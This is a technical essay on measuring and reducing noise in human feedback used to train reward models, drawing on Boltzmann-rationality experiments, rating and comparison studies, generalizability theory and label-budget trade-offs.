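In the simulations, assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a β. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this, and the most useful concerns mistakes. Suppose a person picks an option that is g points worse than the best one. If the system assumes a β of β̂, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most

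exp(−β̂ g).

This limit shrinks exponentially as β̂ grows. When two options differ by one point in true reward, the probability of a slip under that reward is 27 percent if β̂ is 1 and 0.7 percent if β̂ is 5. A system that assumes a β of 5 will therefore tend to infer a different reward to explain the slip.

Suppose the true β is 1 and the reward gap is one point. Assuming a β of 5 lowers the average log-probability of a label under the true reward by 0.77, while assuming a β of 0.2 lowers it by 0.07. The overestimate lowers it eleven times as much, although both assumptions are wrong by a factor of five.

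According to another proposition, the system becomes more confident as β̂ rises, but the proof covers only the two extremes. When β̂ is 0, the system learns nothing from the labels, and when β̂ is infinite, it rules out every reward under which the person's choice wasn't the best available.

The remaining proposition is wrong as stated. According to it, if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β̂ is, so a low guess would do no harm. Suppose A is 0.1 points better than B under the true reward and 2 points better under another candidate. If the person picks A and β̂ is 1, that choice has a probability of 52 percent under the true reward and 88 percent under the other candidate, which therefore fits better. The proof does not account for the denominator in the Boltzmann formula. The simulations and the result on mistakes still support guessing low,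 although low guesses made the inferred tile values less accurate even when the resulting behavior was just as good.

The asymmetry also depends on a fixed reward scale. Ghosal and colleagues considered only rewards for which the squares of the four tile values add up to 1, so the system couldn't shrink the reward to make up for an excessive β. A language model's reward model can make up for a wrong β by rescaling its rewards if the same β applies to every label. When it learns from two feedback types, however, rescaling can't correct a wrong ratio between their β's. If the true β for demonstrations is a quarter of the β for comparisons and the developer assumes the two are equal, mistakes in the demonstrations will count for too much.

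### Why the most informative type changes

In the simulations, when demonstrations and comparisons had the same β, demonstrations were more informative if β was high, and comparisons were more informative if it was low. Comparisons did better at low β even though a comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration is a choice among a huge number of possible behaviors and can provide far more.

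Ghosal and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified example. Each thing a person might care about has two extreme options, which suit opposite tastes, and a larger number of cautious options, which reveal less about the person's taste. Noisy demonstrators usually end up with a cautious option because there are so many of them. A comparison can leave out the cautious options, but it has to be about the thing the person cares about, and most comparisons will miss that if there are many possibilities. With the settings the researchers chose, demonstrations overtook comparisons at a β of about 1.

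A system that chooses which type of feedback to request can therefore choose badly if it has the wrong β. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A system that used 1 for all three treated comparisons as less reliable than they were, and using the correct β to choose questions made a large difference. When demonstrations were the most reliable type and the system used 10 for all three, using the correct β to interpret the answers mattered more than using it to choose the questions.

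### Seven people and a slippery marker

In the user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. The fitted β worked better than a β of 1 for demonstrations, and better still when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The difference was not significant for comparisons alone, because participants were nearly always right.

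The researchers deliberately made demonstrations harder, so the results don't establish that people are worse at them. The marker moved six times a second and continued in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time, a drawing of both paths and a count of the steps on each color. They also gave all 25 demonstrations before the first comparison, so they had more practice by then. The study shows that fitting β helps when one type is much noisier than another, but the noise came largely from a moving-marker interface that people don't use when they write model answers for a chatbot.

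The evidence is also weaker than 35 trials would suggest, because the standard errors treat each person's five trials as if they came from different people. Calibration is hard to transfer to chatbots, because we can tell people that a red tile is worth three points, but not how many points a good poem is worth. We could estimate β using factual questions with known answers, but that estimate may not hold for poems.

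### Sensitivity to simulated noise

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, most involving robot movement or driving. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions" (which assign a value to a group of similar situations) and preferences between two such groups. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and the behavior of expert agents. When the labels contained no errors, the two group-based types generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

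The researchers then added noise. For ratings, they added a random error with a standard deviation of ten times the noise level, so a level of 0.1 means a typical error of about one point. For comparisons, they disturbed the underlying rewards and worked out the winner again, which mostly affects close pairs. For demonstrations, they shifted the recorded states and actions by a fraction of their usual spread. (They call the noise level β too, but here a larger β means more noise.)

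As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions kept more of it. Models trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it. This correlation was a poor predictor of how well the agents finally performed. In an environment with a humanoid robot, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true one. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents' performance, particularly when the feedback consisted of corrections.

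These experiments measure how much damage a given amount of noise does, not how much noise people produce, and the harm in practice depends on both. If a unit of noise did twice as much damage to ratings as to descriptions, but people produced three times as much noise when describing, ratings would still be the better choice. People might well find describing difficult, since they would have to put a value on a typical combination of joint angles and speeds. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect.

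The same noise level is also not necessarily the same amount of error across feedback types. For example, there is no reason to treat an error of one rating point as equivalent to moving a robot's joints by a tenth of their usual range. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to set realistic noise values, which the feedback-type term in the RLHF-Blender formula would also need.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

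Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected 1-to-7 ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of chatbot responses. They converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which response scored higher. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of results, after combining three people's labels in each format.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first response | Comparison: second response |
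|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first response | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second response | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats give different results on 59.4 percent of pairs. In most of these cases, one format produces a tie and the other a winner. The formats produce opposite winners on 14.2 percent of pairs, about a third of the pairs for which both produce a winner.

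Thirteen people gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons, so these figures don't show that people contradict themselves. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparison agreed with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "tie", and got 62.7 percent. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1 percent. Changing both the format and the people therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing only the people. The format may still have some effect, because two panels of three should agree more often than a panel and a single person.

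The researchers also collected ratings on the same 1–7 scale with both responses shown side by side. These contradicted the separate ratings on 58 percent of pairs, so disagreement this frequent can occur without a difference in response scale.

#### The same experts in both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people give both ratings and pairwise comparisons. They incorrectly describe Bansal's study as having done this too. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting were split into three panels of five. The experts in each panel rated 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, then compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day break.

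The experts agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each comparison-based ranking used 612 judgements and each rating-based ranking used 50, so errors could average out more in the comparison-based rankings. The comparisons took the experts about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took about 7.

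A fairer test converts each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. On this test, Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. The coarse rating scale may explain part of the remaining gap. At least one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81 percent of ratings, which must produce ties on about a third of pairs, even if that expert can see differences between the tied paintings. Practice may also have raised agreement on comparisons, since the experts always gave ratings first.

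High agreement can also come from choosing pairs that are easy to compare. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who compared how well captions matched their images were nearly unanimous, partly because many of the pairs differed greatly in quality. Consistent with this, Bansal and colleagues found that the responses in contradictory pairs had closer ratings.

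#### Separating the format's effect from ordinary inconsistency

Zhao and colleagues mainly compare experts with one another, and Bansal and colleagues compare different people, so neither study's main results show how often one person's ratings contradict that person's own comparisons. That rate would also need a baseline, because people can change their answers even when the format stays the same. The painting experts did so 7 to 22 percent of the time when they judged a pair again.

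Suppose a rater favors response A with probability p when comparing and q when rating, and leave ties aside. The two formats contradict each other with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two comparisons of the same pair contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), and two sets of ratings with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

D<sub>across</sub> − (D<sub>comparing</sub> + D<sub>rating</sub>) / 2 = (p − q)².

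If a rater favors A 80 percent of the time in both formats, two of her judgments will disagree 32 percent of the time whether or not the format changes, so the difference between her cross-format and within-format disagreement rates is zero. If she favors A 80 percent of the time when comparing and 20 percent when rating, her judgments will disagree 68 percent of the time across formats and 32 percent within either one, a difference of 36 percentage points. Measuring this difference requires the same people to judge the same pairs twice in each format.

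### Feedback type as a fixed facet

Feedback type is a fixed facet because there are only a handful of formats, and developers choose among them for a reason rather than at random. Even if there were many formats, three would be too few to estimate the variance between them, because the 95 percent interval would run from 0.3 to about 40 times the estimate. It is more useful to ask how each type behaves.

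The simplest way to fix a facet is to average over its levels, as in Brennan's example of the three essay prompts. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, do this with 419 Norwegian pupils' texts that two raters scored on eight scales, such as spelling and organization. With p for pupils and s for scales, fixing the scales changes the universe-score variance from σ²(p) to

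σ²(p) + σ²(ps) / 8.

Dependability rises from 0.89 to 0.95, but Huebner and colleagues warn against fixing a facet just to get the higher number.

We can't average scores across feedback types, because a rating of 7 and a win have no common unit. Multivariate generalizability theory instead treats feedback type as a fixed facet and estimates separate variance components for each type, along with the covariances between types. Dividing a covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives a correlation, which doesn't depend on the units of either score.

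*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao) applies the method to an AP Chinese writing exam, with task type as the fixed facet. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two email replies, and the same two people scored every piece. The table gives the main components and the correlations calculated from them.

| Component | Stories | Emails | Covariance | Correlation |
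|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.302 | 0.80 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.097 | 1.04 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.50 |
| Student × prompt | 0.093 | 0.297 | – | – |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | – | – |

The correlation of 0.80 means that students who write good stories tend to write good emails, but the two tasks measure somewhat different abilities. Rater severity seems to carry over completely from one task to the other. Its estimated correlation is above 1 because there were only two raters; a true correlation cannot exceed 1. A rater's leaning toward a particular student carries over only partly. The last two rows have no covariance because each prompt belongs to only one task type.

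We can use these components to estimate the reliability of a score that combines the types. With two raters and two prompts of each type, the reliability is 0.755 for stories, 0.719 for emails and 0.81 for the average of both. But adding labels can also make a combined score less reliable. In a separate analysis with human and AI raters as the two fixed levels, adding a second AI rater to one human and one AI lowered the reliability of email scores, because the less reliable AI ratings then had two thirds of the weight instead of half. The same could happen when a developer pools a few careful comparisons with many less reliable ratings.

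Applying the method to feedback types would require the same raters to both rate and compare the same pairs of responses, at least twice in each format. Each pair would have two universe scores, the average rating gap and the average log-odds of the comparison. If these correlated at nearly 1, the formats would differ mainly in noise, and a separate β for each type would be enough. A correlation well below 1 would mean that people reward different qualities in the two formats, and the developer would have to decide which reward to train on.

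Demonstrations don't fit this design because a person who writes an answer is not judging a response that others have also judged. Comparing the noise in demonstrations with the noise in other feedback types still requires a known reward, such as the points on the colored tiles.

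## Occasion and training stage

Suppose raters agree less in June than they did in March. Some of them may judge the same answer differently from day to day, and may have done the June labeling on bad days. Their standards may also have drifted, for instance if three months of reading chatbot answers has made them impatient with caveats. Or the chatbot may have improved so much that its answers are harder to tell apart, even if the raters haven't changed.

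Relabeling the March answers rules out the last explanation, because those answers are the same as before. Telling wavering from drift takes repeats at several different delays. Suppose a rater's standard wanders at random over time, and each rating also contains a fresh slip with variance σ²(e). Two ratings of the same response, t weeks apart, then have an average squared difference of

2σ²(e) + gt,

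where g is the variance that drift adds each week. If a rater's scores differ as much after one day as after three months, she is only wavering and g is zero. If the average squared difference is 2 after a day and 8 after twelve weeks, g is about 0.5. Memory can distort this comparison, because it makes a rater look steadier over short delays, and her larger differences over long delays then look like drift.

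Generalizability theory is better suited to wavering than to drift because it treats occasions as interchangeable. Dynamic rater models take the order of occasions into account.

### Occasion as a hidden facet

When each rater labels each item only once, an analyst cannot distinguish a temporary judgment from a stable preference. An analyst can also mistake an effect of the day for an effect of the task. If a company schedules coding answers for Mondays and medical answers for Fridays, raters who score more harshly when tired at the end of the week will appear to be harsher on medical answers.

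Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) describe this problem in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, which analyzed hands-on science tests for fifth- and sixth-graders. In one task, pupils worked out which of three paper towels soaks up the most water. In another, they tested which surroundings sow bugs prefer. When pupils did each task once, the interaction between pupil and task accounted for 82 percent of the variance in scores. Some pupils did well with towels and badly with bugs, and others did the reverse. The researchers concluded that the choice of tasks was the main source of error, and estimated that a reliable science score would require about 23 tasks.

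Twenty-six of the pupils did both tasks in May and again in October. Two raters scored their notebooks, with these results:

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 0.07 | 4% |
| Pupil × task | 0.63 | 32% |
| Pupil × task × occasion | 1.16 | 59% |
| Everything else | 0.11 | 6% |

The May scores alone would not have been enough to separate the two interactions. The analysis would have estimated the pupil × task component at 0.63 + 1.16 = 1.79, or 91 percent of the variance, but almost two thirds of that would have been performance that didn't carry over to October.

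Lee Cronbach and three colleagues raised this objection in 1997. Shavelson and two co-authors reanalyzed their data in 1999, in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, and agreed that both interactions mattered. The correction affects the remedy because sorting tasks into similar groups before sampling them can reduce the pupil × task component, but not the variation that arises when pupils do the same task well on one day and badly on another.

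Such evidence is scarce because testing everyone twice is expensive. *On the Assessment of Science Achievement* (Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo, 1998) called the May and October comparison perhaps the only study of occasions in hands-on science tests. *The Dependability and Interchangeability of Assessment Methods in Science* (Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue, 2000) later investigated occasion as a "hidden source of error variance" by giving eighth-graders two electricity tests twice, about a month apart.

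The percentages don't transfer to reward labels. In the school study, the pupils' performance changed, while the raters who scored the notebooks added almost no error. In reward data, the rater corresponds to the pupil and the response to the task, so Dev's change of mind corresponds to the 59 percent. The study was also small. Pupils may have learned or forgotten things over the summer holiday between the two tests, so the 59 percent probably includes some lasting change as well as temporary variation.

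### How often people repeat their own choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Chose the same answer again | Share |
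|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The repeat rate is surprisingly low, given that these people were judging answers to their own questions and a language model had picked out pairs that differed substantially. One reason is that a switch to "about the same" counts as a change, and about 18 percent of all judgments in the study were ties. Someone who answered at random with that share of ties would pick the same side again only 41 percent of the time. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs.

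Even without ties, a repeat rate of 68 percent could arise in different ways. If every pair is equally hard, people pick their usual answer 80 percent of the time. Alternatively, 36 percent of pairs could be perfectly clear and the rest coin tosses, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A reward model could correctly predict people's choices at most 80 percent of the time in the first case and 68 percent in the second. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8 percent of the time. The same calculation puts the limit for strong preferences somewhere between 74 and 85 percent, so the model may have little room to improve. This is only a rough guide, given the ties and the ten participants.

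*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much steadier ratings. Eight people rated how similar two chatbot responses were, from 1 to 5, and each saw three of the pairs again later in the same round with the responses swapped. All 24 repeat ratings were within one point of the original, and 16 were identical. Repeats of the separate ratings for meaning and form were also all within one point. Two different people's ratings were within one point of each other 78 to 84 percent of the time. Raters apparently agreed with themselves more than with one another, although with only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could be as high as 12 percent.

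The two results are compatible. In Qiu and colleagues' study, a repeat could come after only a dozen other items, so people's judgments had little time to change, and some people may have remembered their answers. A one-point change on a five-point scale also counts as near agreement, whereas a small change of mind can reverse a comparison. The experts on Chinese painting were more consistent than the ChatGPT users but still reversed 7 to 22 percent of their comparisons on a second look.

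### Checking individual raters

Repeating a few items per rater can expose random clicking but little else. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items for each rater. If a rater's true repeat rate is 80 percent, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish this rater from one who guesses between two answers, but not from one whose true rate is 75 percent.

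Repeats also take time, and Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, warns that the extra work can make raters tired or careless. Amidei suggests looking for circular preferences instead. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and then C to A, the choices are inconsistent. This check requires all three comparisons among the same three responses, but the rater doesn't have to repeat any of them.

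A rater can often pass this test by guessing. When ties aren't allowed, random choices avoid a circle 75 percent of the time, and Amidei considers the test unsuitable for data without ties. In a Boltzmann model with a β of 1 and responses one point apart, a rater avoids circles 87 percent of the time, only 12 percentage points more than by guessing. When ties are allowed, random choices avoid a circle 48 percent of the time, which leaves more room to detect inconsistency.

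The test also misses changes that last a whole session. A rater who is impatient all Friday and marks down every long answer can rank three responses consistently, even if she would have ranked them differently on Monday. A rater may also produce a circle without changing her mind if she prefers A to B for its accuracy but C to A for its tone.

### Why similar items are a poor substitute for repeats

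Most datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 19.9 percent of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7 percent of 673 in PluriHarms.

Neither figure is a retest rate. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, people's scores differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time. The rate varied greatly between these pairs:

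| Topic of the two prompts | Average scores | Differ by more than 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6 and 6 | 11% |
| Finding security flaws in software | 48 and 49 | 37% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 42% |

The Goldman Sachs prompts seemed harmless to nearly everyone, so scores could not vary much. In the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed, which suggests that many people reacted to the wording in the same way. Asking them to score the same prompt twice would not have revealed this effect.

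In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores differed by 15 points or more, but the prompt, response and model were all the same in only 44 of those 136. In one of these 44 repeats, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 because their scores differed, so calculating a retest rate also requires the number of identical items that received similar scores. That number is at most 547, the total number of pairs with similar scores, so the retest rate could be anywhere from 7 to 100 percent.

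In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues found a much higher PRISM figure, 55 percent of 43,933 pairs. The rate was almost the same for loosely related prompts as for identical ones. Many of these pairs probably contain different answers, which can deserve different scores, because PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to the same prompt.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency depends more on the person or on the topic. For each rater and each theme of harm in PluriHarms, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores within the theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of the rater's prompts picked at random. A low ratio means the rater gave the theme's prompts similar scores.

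This ratio, a measure of inconsistency, varied more between themes (a variance of 0.036) than between raters (0.008), with a residual of 0.026. These are variances in the ratio, not in the labels. Removing a few unreliable raters would probably do little to reduce inconsistency, and background traits poorly predicted who would be inconsistent. But a theme that includes both mild and shocking prompts will have a high ratio even if every rater is consistent, so some of the difference between themes may come from how varied their prompts are.

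### Errors that raters share

Averaging over many raters removes wavering only if different raters err in opposite directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could push many raters the same way. They propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings over answers that move on to advice.

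Suppose raters would otherwise split evenly between a validating answer and an advising one. If 20 percent of labels come from raters under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer, its share of all labels is

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53.

Collecting more labels would make the 53 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 50 percent, even if the raters work independently.

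The reward model would then score the validating answer log(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12 points higher than the advising one. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the validating answer over the advising one by exp(0.12 / 0.1) = 3.3, so a small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the chatbot.

Correlation between raters causes a different problem. If everybody at one contractor has the same bad week, their labels contain less information than their number suggests. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ between people in the same group, the effective number of raters is

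N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of independent raters is only about 48. Correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't, by itself, bias it toward either answer.

In generalizability theory, when conditions in a particular week change how all raters compare two responses, the effect adds to the response × occasion component. Spreading the work over more weeks reduces this error, but hiring more raters for the same week does not. If the cause, such as stress, is constant, adding weeks doesn't help because every occasion has the same bias.

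The hypothesis is untested, and the numbers above are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from preference comparisons, and that nobody has directly measured the correlation between preference raters. They predict that raters' preference for validating answers will grow with their exposure to distressing content. A company could check this prediction in its own records, but raters with more exposure may also have received different prompts or worked on a newer model. It would be better to randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material, then have them all judge the same anchor items.

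PluriHarms provides some evidence that inconsistent raters can lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. When they simulated panels of five people, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. However, this is a difference between people, so it doesn't show that becoming less consistent makes anyone more permissive. It also has no established connection with stress.

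### When the answers get better

Under the Boltzmann model, labels can look noisier when only the chatbot has changed. Suppose two raters share a reward and both have a β of 1 throughout training. Early on, one response in each pair is 2 points better than the other. Each rater picks it 88 percent of the time, so they agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79. As training continues, the gap shrinks.

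| Reward gap | A rater picks the better response | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

By the time the gap is 0.5, agreement has fallen from 79 to 53 percent, barely better than chance, although neither rater has become less careful. A developer who believed the gap was still 2 would conclude that β had fallen to 0.25, because 0.25 × 2 = 1 × 0.5. A developer using the RLHF-Blender formula, which includes a term for training progress, would make the same mistake if they estimated that term from new responses alone.

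To avoid it, the developer can keep some early pairs as anchor items and have the same raters judge them again later. The reward gap in those pairs is still 2, so any fall in agreement on them must come from β. The table shows three possible results, all with 79 percent agreement on the anchors at the start and 53 percent on new pairs at the end.

| Later agreement on anchors | β at the end | Gap in new pairs |
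|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 61% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 53% | 0.25 | 2 |

In the middle row, the log-odds of picking the better anchor have fallen from 2 to 1, so β has halved. The log-odds for the new pairs are 0.5, so with β at 0.5 the quality gap is 1. The raters have become less consistent, and the responses have become closer in quality. Without the anchors, the developer would see the same 53 percent in all three cases.

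The calculation fails if raters' standards have changed. A rater who has got used to excellent answers may find both answers in an anchor pair equally poor, which shrinks the gap between them. Using several anchors with different strengths and weaknesses helps to detect this. A lower β shrinks the log-odds on every anchor in the same proportion, whereas a new dislike of caveats affects only the pairs in which one answer has a caveat. If new raters have replaced old ones, the anchor results will also reflect differences between the two groups.

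Whether the gap shrinks in practice depends partly on how the developer forms pairs. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of meaning, wording, structure and style. Responses by the same model to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses by different models became less alike on 14 of 21. This suggests that pairs from a single model may be getting harder to tell apart and pairs from two models easier, although the measures don't capture quality, and two very different answers can be equally good. A developer who switched from one kind of pair to the other partway through training could see agreement rise or fall with no change in the raters.

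## Planning data collection from variance components

A developer who can afford four labels per response still has to decide who should give them and when. The best choice depends on which components of the noise are large. Take these invented components, which add up to 1:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Response | 0.40 |
| Response × rater (lasting tastes) | 0.20 |
| Response × occasion (shifts that all raters share) | 0.05 |
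| Residual (slips and changes of mind) | 0.35 |

Severity isn't in the table because it cancels when the same raters judge the responses being compared. A single label has a reliability of 0.40. With four raters on one day, the error variance is 0.20/4 + 0.05 + 0.35/4 = 0.1875, and the reliability rises to 0.40 / 0.5875 = 0.68. The reliability is 0.65 with two raters who each judge the response on two days, and only 0.57 with one rater on four days. Even with daily labels for a year, one rater's reliability could not exceed 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, because repetition doesn't remove the rater's own tastes.

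The best design depends on the sizes of the variance components. The second column below swaps the sizes of the two interactions, as might happen if news events kept changing which answers looked best. In the third column, nearly all the error comes from slips.

| Four labels from | Tastes differ (0.20, 0.05, 0.35) | Days differ (0.05, 0.20, 0.35) | Mostly slips (0.02, 0.02, 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
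| Four raters, one day | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Two raters, two days each | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| One rater, four days | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Four raters, each on a different day | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The design in the last row always gives the lowest error variance, because using a new rater and a new day for every label divides the whole error variance by four. This makes it a good way to collect labels, but the developer can't tell which component caused a disagreement, because no rater returns and no two raters share a day.

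For an assistant that adapts to one user, the labels should also measure that user's tastes. The signal is then 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, and four labels from the user, one on each of four days, have a reliability of 0.86.

These figures also depend on how much the responses differ. If training reduces the variance between responses from 0.40 to 0.10 while the errors stay the same, the reliability of one label drops to 0.14 and that of four raters on one day to 0.35. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated an AI judge with a constant error rate of 4.7 percent. Changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved a standard reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A D study therefore needs new estimates when the chatbot changes.

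| Largest source of error | Remedy | Poor use of money |
|---|---|---|
| Rater severity | Comparisons, or the same raters for all responses to a prompt | Repeats by the same rater |
| Response × rater | More raters, or separate reward models for different tastes | Repeats by the same rater |
| Response × occasion | Labels spread over more days | More raters on the same day |
| Residual | More labels from anyone, shorter shifts | Recruiting new raters just for variety |
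| Position of the responses | Both orders, in equal numbers | More labels in one order |

### Labels per item against number of items

The calculation so far treats each response separately, as an exam board treats each pupil, but a reward model learns from all the responses together. If it has been trained on thousands of answers with caveats, a wrong label on one of them has little effect. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes the choice in its simplest form, where 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. Labelling each example three times gives more reliable labels, but covering more examples may give a more accurate model.

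A simple model shows why. Suppose the reward model predicts quality from features such as accuracy and length. Let s² be the variance in quality that these features miss, and e² the error variance of one label. With N responses and r independent labels on each, the variance of a learned feature weight is proportional to

(s² + e²/r) / N.

If the budget is B labels, then N = B/r, and the expression becomes

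(r s² + e²) / B.

If the total number of labels is fixed, collecting more labels per response can only increase the variance of the learned weights. In the first example, e² is 0.60. Suppose the features explain 0.30 of the response variance and miss 0.10. Going from one label per response to four raises the reliability of each response's average from 0.40 to as much as 0.73, but it also raises the variance of the learned weights by 43 percent, because the model is trained on a quarter as many responses.

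The result changes if responses are expensive. If each response costs c to produce and each label costs a, the best number of labels per response is about √(e²c / s²a). A pair of chatbot answers might cost a cent to produce and 50 cents to label, which gives 0.35, so the developer should label each pair once. An AI agent's attempt at a large software task might cost $15 to run and $10 to judge, which gives three labels per attempt.

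Research on other kinds of labels mostly agrees. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that when examples are cheap and labels expensive, it is better to label many examples once, if the workers are good enough. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowd workers judge images to test descriptions of what parts of a neural network respond to, and plotted error against cost. Two raters per image were best for most budgets when the analysis started with no information about the images. When it started from another AI model's guesses, one rater was best. Similarly, a second rating of each new item is less useful for a reward model that has already learned from other items.

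Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, simulated two ways to spend a budget on labels for emotions in conversations. One policy spread the labels evenly across items, and the other gave three labels to some items and none to the rest. Even spreading did better at all five budgets on all three datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 15 cases. They also measured how much each vote helped predict another rater's label for the same item. On one dataset, the first vote raised the predicted probability of the correct label by a geometric average of 79 percent, and the second raised it by a further 25 percent.

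The simulation provides limited evidence about training. Its forecasting model had already learned from other data and used the votes as inputs to predict the labels of the next conversation turn, so items without votes got poor forecasts. A reward model has to judge new responses that have no votes, so the relevant test is to train one on each kind of dataset.

#### A test with reward models

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes developing chatbots that play characters in social apps, comes close to this test. Three raters judged each response pair, and the researchers trained reward models on different selections of the labels. The table shows their accuracy on test pairs where all three raters agreed.

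| Training labels | Model that scores responses separately | Model that reads both responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| One label per pair, chosen at random | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| All three labels | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Only unanimous pairs | 70.9% | 72.9% |

A single label per pair worked as well as three, at a third of the cost. The researchers didn't spend the savings on new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much a developer would gain from doing so. The differences between the three trained versions are also small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers warn that labels about engagement are subjective and that factual tasks may need more agreement.

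On test pairs with one random label each, training seemed to help much less, raising the first model's accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 percent. The researchers conclude that evaluation needs several reviewers per pair. I think that is right for measuring a model's accuracy, but not for finding out which of two models is better. If each label is right 75 percent of the time and the errors are random, a four-point improvement will look like two points. A majority of three labels is right 84 percent of the time, so the same improvement would look like 2.8 points. But for the same money, the developer could test three times as many pairs with single labels, which would reduce the sampling error by a factor of 1.7 and more than make up for the smaller difference.

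Repeated labels are still useful for learning which pairs people disagree about, but ordinary training may fail to capture this information. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models gave disputed and undisputed pairs similar score gaps, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

The training method also affects how much label quality matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated labels with different values of β. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong, but models trained by classification lost less accuracy as errors became more common.

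### Errors that more items don't remove

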